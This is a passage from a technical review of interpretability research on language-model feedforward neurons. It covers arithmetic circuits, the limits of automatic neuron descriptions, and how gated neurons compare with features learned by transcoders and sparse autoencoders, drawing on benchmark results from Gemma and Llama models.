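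These neurons also offer rare evidence about the separate roles of the two input rows. In neuron 18.8887, the gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up value responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product combines the two conditions, as expected under the multiplication account.

Feucht and colleagues classify 17 of the 28 neurons as split on the hours task, meaning that the gate row responds to one number and the up-projection row to the other. Their numerical test is weaker than this definition. It requires each row to favor one of the two numbers by at least half but doesn't check that the rows favor different ones. On plain addition, both rows of all 28 neurons respond to both numbers, possibly because the model has partly mixed the numbers before layer 18. So the same up-projection row can respond to one quantity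 in one task and a mixture of two in another.

Other estimates of how many neurons arithmetic needs vary widely. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports that about 1 percent of the neurons in a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B is enough for high faithfulness. In the same model, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that an average of 60.3 percent of the neurons in the relevant layers belong to a circuit for at least one digit position. The second figure comes from a test of how well neurons' activations distinguish between digits. Many neurons may carry this information even if the model could answer correctly without them, which would explain much of the difference.

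### Circuits that are too large to read

A circuit can be a tiny fraction of a model and still be too large for a person to understand. Arora and colleagues interpreted 23 of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit. Connections are harder still because there are far more of them. For the agreement tasks, they started from 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80 percent.

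In a follow-up, *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the interpretation of a circuit's neurons. Their system records how much each input token contributes to a neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate answer. It then groups neurons with similar records, and a language model describes each group. On the capitals questions, the system formed 64 groups.

For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting the group labeled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 percent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing most other groups had little effect, so a group can have a clear label and still be unnecessary for the answer.

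### Limits of automatic descriptions

Most automatic descriptions of neurons are based on texts that activate them strongly, and they often focus on the words just before the activation. Arora and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons in later layers depend increasingly on text further back.

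Descriptions can also miss a neuron's role in a task. In the addition circuits that Arora and colleagues traced, neuron 21.10677 identifies sums ending in 1 almost perfectly, but its description is about the word "and" before lists. Neuron 28.10436 identifies sums ending in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents and history. Such descriptions may be accurate for ordinary text but help little in explaining the sum.

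In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group circuit nodes by their descriptions. For questions about capitals in Gemma 2 2B, it assigned only 21.6 percent of the neurons to a group, although it had separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. For addition problems, where the nodes were transcoder features, only 12 of 1,885 group names referred to an arithmetic mechanism, while most referred to digits or other surface features of the prompt. Yet a language model asked to pick a group's member from ten descriptions was right 87 percent of the time. Patel and colleagues point out that such a score shows that a group is coherent, not that it explains the computation.

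### Templated tasks

Nearly all of these circuits come from prompts with a fixed form and a one-word answer. Counterfactual prompts are easy to write for such tasks, but ordinary text rarely has an obvious counterpart. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the agreement experiment, this time choosing nodes by comparing activations with zero instead of with their values on counterfactual prompts. Hidden activations still gave the smallest circuits, though the sentences came from the same templates.

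Rewording the prompts helps test how general a circuit is. Feucht and colleagues rephrased a weekday question as one about a deadline. The model got 40.8 percent right, both unmodified and with only the 28 neurons active in layer 18. With those neurons set to zero, it got 22.4 percent right. A months question about a pregnancy was less informative because the unmodified model was right only 18.8 percent of the time.

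*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares circuits for symbolic arithmetic, computer code and word problems in three Llama models. The circuits overlap, and keeping or removing the shared part shows that it is necessary and sufficient for the arithmetic. This makes it less likely that arithmetic circuits reflect only one way of writing the question. Longer answers remain mostly untested, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues name free-form text as an open problem for RelP.

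## Neurons compared with features learned by transcoders

Most interpretability researchers train a separate sparse network on a model's activations and use the features it learns, rather than neurons, as their basic units. They usually do this because neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Gated neurons are polysemantic when all their activations are considered, but much less clearly so when only the strongest are. In late layers, many of the features that transcoders use most often are close copies of single neurons. Transcoders still have advantages, mainly for rare and specific concepts and for weak activations.

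### The argument for learned features

SAEs and transcoders both learn a sparse dictionary, a large set of features of which only a few are active on any token. An SAE rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder receives a feedforward block's input $x$ and predicts the block's output. A common form computes

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_1)+b_2,$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has an encoder row that reads the input and a decoder column that it adds to the output. A transcoder is therefore an ungated block, much wider than the original and with far fewer active units. One layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, while a typical transcoder for it has 262,144 features.

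The argument for using such features instead of neurons has three premises:

1. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts.
2. A sparse dictionary separates these concepts into features with one meaning each.
3. The features describe what the block computes, not just patterns that help the dictionary match its output.

Researchers usually state only the first two premises. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), for example, calls it widely recognized that most neurons are polysemantic and presents SAEs as a partial remedy. But without the third premise, a dictionary could be easy to interpret and still describe the model poorly.

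A transcoder can do well on the standard measures of interpretability, sparsity and fidelity without its features matching separate steps in the block's computation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda assessed interpretability by having a person look for patterns in the texts that activate a feature. They measured sparsity by the average number of active features per token, and fidelity by how much the model's loss changes when the transcoder replaces the block.

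### How polysemantic gated neurons are

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first released in 2024), Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random SAE features from Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were clearly harder to interpret than the features and typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Anthropic hasn't published the model's architecture, so these neurons may not be gated.

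Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, tested two models with gated blocks. A language model described each SAE feature or neuron from 40 texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which of 200 texts would activate it. Half of the 200 did. Median accuracy for SAE features was 0.74 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.83 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers considered only the 32 most active neurons on each token, median accuracy for neurons was 0.59 in Gemma and 0.53 in Llama, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

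These activating texts came evenly from ten levels of activation strength, so most of them activated the unit only weakly or moderately. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested strong activations separately in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They gave a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked it which unit another text belonged to. The model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features when the test used only the texts with the strongest activations. When the texts covered the whole range of activations, its accuracy fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features.

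Shabalin and Piotrowski also scored each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, because a single description of both would often have to cover two different things. The first premise is therefore well supported for whole neurons, but less so for the strongest activations of one sign.

Even these activations can be mixed. Neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B activates positively on "red" and "transparent", and its 4,096 strongest positive activations also include "display", "visible" and "redirect".

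### Hidden activations on benchmarks for SAEs

In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) evaluated hidden activations with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They tested the activations unmodified, and again with all but the ten largest on each token set to zero. The table gives results for one middle layer of each model. "Untrained" means the weights were random.

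| Units | Description | Probing | Absorption (lower is better) | Removing a false cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| All hidden activations | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
| Ten largest | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Untrained | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
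| SAE features | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.097 | 0.219 |
| All hidden activations | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.000 | 0.048 |
| Ten largest | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.000 | 0.030 |
| Untrained | 0.656 | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.053 |

The description score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations from an automatically generated description. Probing tests whether a few units are enough to detect a known concept, such as sentiment. Absorption measures how much a simple concept, such as a word's first letter, is spread across extra features. The last column measures how well removing 20 units stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession.

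Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs have only a small advantage over the original hidden activations. The untrained models show that some of the tests are weak evidence either way. Models with random weights get probing scores of about 0.80 and 0.84, close to those of trained models. They also show almost no absorption, so the neurons' perfect absorption scores aren't evidence of meaningful features. The false-cue test favors SAEs, but its scores were unstable when Ye and colleagues changed the number of removed units.

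The description score separates trained from untrained models more clearly. SAE features score 0.07 higher than all hidden activations, but only 0.01 higher than the ten largest. This agrees with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that the strongest activations are the easiest to interpret.

One author also rated 50 units of each kind from Gemma 2 2B without knowing their origin, and found a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the version with only the ten largest activations, 15 SAE features and 27 transcoder features. Like most of the neurons, 70 percent of the SAE features had no clear pattern. The transcoder's lead came mostly from features for surface patterns, such as a particular word. Features for broader concepts were about equally common in all four groups, at 8 to 11 each. One rater's judgments on 50 units of each kind can't establish small differences.

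Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons did better than transcoder features in probing. For each of 113 classification tasks, they chose the best single unit of each kind and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Neurons had the higher average AUC in all eight models, by between 0.011 (Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.071 (Gemma 2 2B). Ye and colleagues found a small transcoder lead in Gemma 2 2B. The difference may be due to the choice of layer, since the table above covers one fixed layer, while Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task. Under either method, a unit can help detect a concept without representing it, as the word-pair results below show.

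### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared transcoder features with neurons directly. They call a feature a neuron feature if it meets two conditions for the same neuron and the same sign:

- Its encoder row has a high cosine with the neuron's effective input direction, the sum or difference of the up-projection and gate rows.
- Its decoder column has a high cosine with the neuron's down-projection column, reversed for the negative sign.

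The threshold is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In most of the 13 public transcoders examined, the features with high cosines on both sides form a separate cluster.

The table gives the results for Gemma 3. "Share of activity" is the proportion of all feature activations that come from matched features.

| Model | Share of dictionary, one late layer (threshold 0.6) | Share of activity, same layer | Share of dictionary, second half of layers (threshold 0.7) | Share of activity, second half |
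|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
| 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |

Matched features are a minority of each dictionary but account for a large share of its activity because they activate, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. That share rises steadily with model size, from 57.9 to 82.8 percent, in the layer two thirds of the way through each model. It doesn't rise consistently when measured with the stricter threshold and averaged over the second half of the layers.

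The matched share of the *dictionary* grows with model size because larger models have more neurons, while all four transcoders have 262,144 features. If every neuron had exactly one matching feature for each sign, matched features would make up 5.3, 7.8, 11.7 and 16.4 percent of the dictionaries, which is close to the stricter averages in the table. In layer 22 of the 4B model, neurons with any match do typically have two.

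The pattern is weaker in some other models. At the stricter threshold, matched features account for 34 percent of activity in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B. In the second half of Qwen3 1.7B, they account for 14 percent, which is less than in its first half.

Matched features also behave like their neurons, though they are more selective. In a sample from Gemma 3 4B, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature was active with a median AUC of 0.977. In layer 22, the typical feature was active only a third as often as its neuron. Matched features made up at least 40 percent of the circuit nodes in the last third of the layers in eight of nine transcoders, and about 38 percent in Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the transcoder features that write to the subspace for addition match the arithmetic neurons from the previous section.

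Ye and colleagues found much less overlap in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Only 3.2 percent of transcoder features had a decoder column with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to some neuron's output column, and for 66 percent the highest similarity was below 0.3. Their threshold is stricter, and the layer is halfway through the model. They also looked for the largest cosine rather than the largest absolute value, so they would have missed features that copy a neuron's negative side, because those features' decoder columns point in the opposite direction to the neuron's output column.

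Ye and colleagues inspected matched and unmatched units, and their results suggest that transcoders tend to copy the more interpretable neurons. The rater could interpret 23 of 50 matched units, but 9 of 50 neurons without a match. Many transcoder features without a match were interpretable too, including 14 that represented broader concepts. Ye and colleagues point out that such features might be finer divisions of what the neurons represent, or artifacts of the transcoder.

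### Testing the unmatched features

A network can imitate a block's output well without copying the block's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained smaller gated blocks to reproduce the output of one block in Gemma 3 4B. One with an eighth as many neurons explained about 85 percent of the output's variance but matched fewer than 1 percent of the original neurons. An accurate transcoder could therefore have features that don't correspond to anything in particular inside the block. Shabalin and Piotrowski used three tests to look for signs of this.

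If features describe the model, separate transcoder training runs should produce the same ones. The table shows how many features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B had close counterparts in a second run with a different random start. JumpReLU transcoders keep every value above a learned threshold, instead of a fixed number of values per token.

| Transcoder | Features found in both runs | Features matching a neuron | Features meeting both conditions |
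|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 32,000 features | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 features | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million features | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 features | 67,000 | 13,000 | at most 13,000 |

In the TopK transcoders, more than 90 percent of neuron-matched features at the smallest and largest sizes reappeared in the second run. Only about 2 percent of the largest dictionary's million features reappeared, and about half of these were neuron-matched. The result was similar for an SAE trained on the same layer's output, where 83 percent of neuron-matched features reappeared but only 1.2 percent of the rest did.

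With JumpReLU, however, more than 50,000 stable features had no matching neuron, so the paper's claim that only neuron features recur reliably doesn't hold for this design. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain these features. The exception matters because Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, which have the highest shares of matched activity, also use JumpReLU.

The block's Jacobian describes how its output responds to small changes in the input. Each active feature contributes the outer product of its decoder column and encoder row to the transcoder's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was the same when the transcoder's Jacobian was computed from only the matched features, and about 0.05 when computed from only the remaining features.

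Some of this contrast follows from the definition, because a feature with the same input and output directions as a neuron will contribute nearly the same matrix as that neuron. The unmatched features add almost no agreement, despite their number. This result is more informative, and it is good evidence against treating those features as an account of how the block responds locally. But a Jacobian describes only the response to small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test whether larger interventions on the unmatched features affect the block and the transcoder in the same way.

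**Movement from initialization.** In a TopK transcoder, the trained encoder rows of features that matched a neuron were nearly orthogonal to their random starting directions. Unmatched rows had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, so about a quarter of a typical row's squared length still lay along a random direction. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features still in use had moved far from their start, whether or not they matched a neuron. As with the stability test, the evidence that unmatched features are arbitrary therefore doesn't extend to the JumpReLU transcoder.

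The encoder's initialization can also create matches between features and neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder rows at neurons' effective input directions, which sped up training and left fewer features permanently inactive. After training, 92 percent of features had a cosine above 0.5 to one of those directions, compared with 11 percent after a random start. So training leaves many encoder rows near where they began, and a match is stronger evidence after a random start.

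### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reproduce a block's output more accurately than a small set of neurons does. On Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the largest hidden activations gave an error larger than the variance of the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the reduced output. With this correction, the model's next-token predictions were closer to those of the original model than with transcoders, but the error in the block's output was still higher than with transcoders.

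They take this as a sign that some of what transcoders reconstruct doesn't matter to the model's behavior. But the comparison favors neurons because their correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, and the transcoders apparently received no matching correction. Google's transcoders also captured more of the model's computation than neurons did in circuits with 10 to 100 active units per token.

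Paulo and colleagues (2025) found that in the ungated Pythia-160M, descriptions of transcoder features lost accuracy more slowly at weaker activations than descriptions of SAE features did. In two gated models, skip transcoders, which add a linear path from input to output, had higher description scores than SAEs, with 79.4 percent against 71.7 in Llama 3.2 1B and 79.6 against 75.8 in Gemma 2 2B. Since SAE features score far above neurons on similar tests, transcoders are a better choice for explaining a unit's full range of activity.

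Transcoder features have their clearest advantage over neurons on specific word pairs, such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best single unit in the first six layers for each of 1,500 pairs, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 percent of the pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature and for none when it was a neuron. Yet a classifier that combined eight neurons could detect the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.98, so the neurons carry the information jointly.

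The advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen3 4B, one transcoder's features matched 21.7 percent of the pairs and another's matched only 2.6 percent, although both detected them equally well. The number of neurons may also matter. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture of experts with about 90,000 routed neurons per layer, the neurons themselves matched 20.1 percent of pairs.

A transcoder can also isolate a meaning that several neurons share. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 4B a prompt asking for a translation of "красное", the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 activated:

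- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent", among other words.
- Neuron 7405 responds to various colors and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to similar-sounding fragments such as "ted" and "red".

One of their TopK transcoders had features whose strongest activations were only on "red". One such feature's decoder column was close to a weighted sum of four neurons' output columns, mainly those of neurons 5039 and 7405. The sum had a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's column, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. This is a good example of what the second premise predicts, but only one case. On the same prompt, Google's transcoder had a feature that copied neuron 5039, including its mixture of "red" and "transparent".

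Clustering can also separate a neuron's meanings without a transcoder, even when no single neuron isolates them. Shabalin and Piotrowski took the strongest activations of 50 neurons and grouped them by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model could match texts to the right group 93 percent of the time, about as well as when transcoder features defined the groups.

Few transcoder features match neurons in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the matching features' share of activity starts near zero and passes 50 percent around the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy. If so, a learned dictionary can add the most in early layers, but it is also hardest there to use neurons to check whether its features are real.

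Transcoders are harder to justify in practice for mixtures of experts because they would need so many features. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend at least four times as many features as the block has neurons, since a narrower transcoder may mostly learn imperfect copies of the neurons. By that rule, a transcoder for one layer of Kimi K3 would need about 11 million features.

### Consequences for up-projection rows

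In late layers, much of what transcoders learn repeatedly is close to a sum or difference of rows that the model already has. These features can therefore help interpret the rows. Let $p$ be the input direction for a neuron's positive activations and $n$ the one for its negative activations:

$$p=w_{\text{gate}}+w_{\text{up}},\qquad n=w_{\text{gate}}-w_{\text{up}}.$$

Solving for the two rows gives

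$$w_{\text{gate}}=\tfrac12(p+n),\qquad w_{\text{up}}=\tfrac12(p-n).$$

If separate transcoder features match $p$ and $n$, the gate row represents what their inputs have in common, and the up-projection row represents how they differ. Neuron 4858 in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B has such a pair. Both features respond to a token's position in its line of text, which helps the model predict line breaks. When the neuron's gate is open, its up-projection row separates the positions that produce positive activations from those that produce negative ones.

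This interpretation requires closer matches than the thresholds guarantee. If the gate and up-projection rows are orthogonal and equally long, each has a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, so a feature whose encoder was just one of the rows would pass the 0.7 threshold. A match at the threshold therefore doesn't show that the feature uses both rows, although many matches are closer than that.

Even a transcoder feature that perfectly matches a neuron omits part of what the neuron does. The feature's activation depends on a single dot product with the input, while a gated neuron's depends on two, one with its gate row and one with its up-projection row. A description of the feature may therefore fit the texts that activate the neuron most but leave out the condition that one of the two rows contributes.
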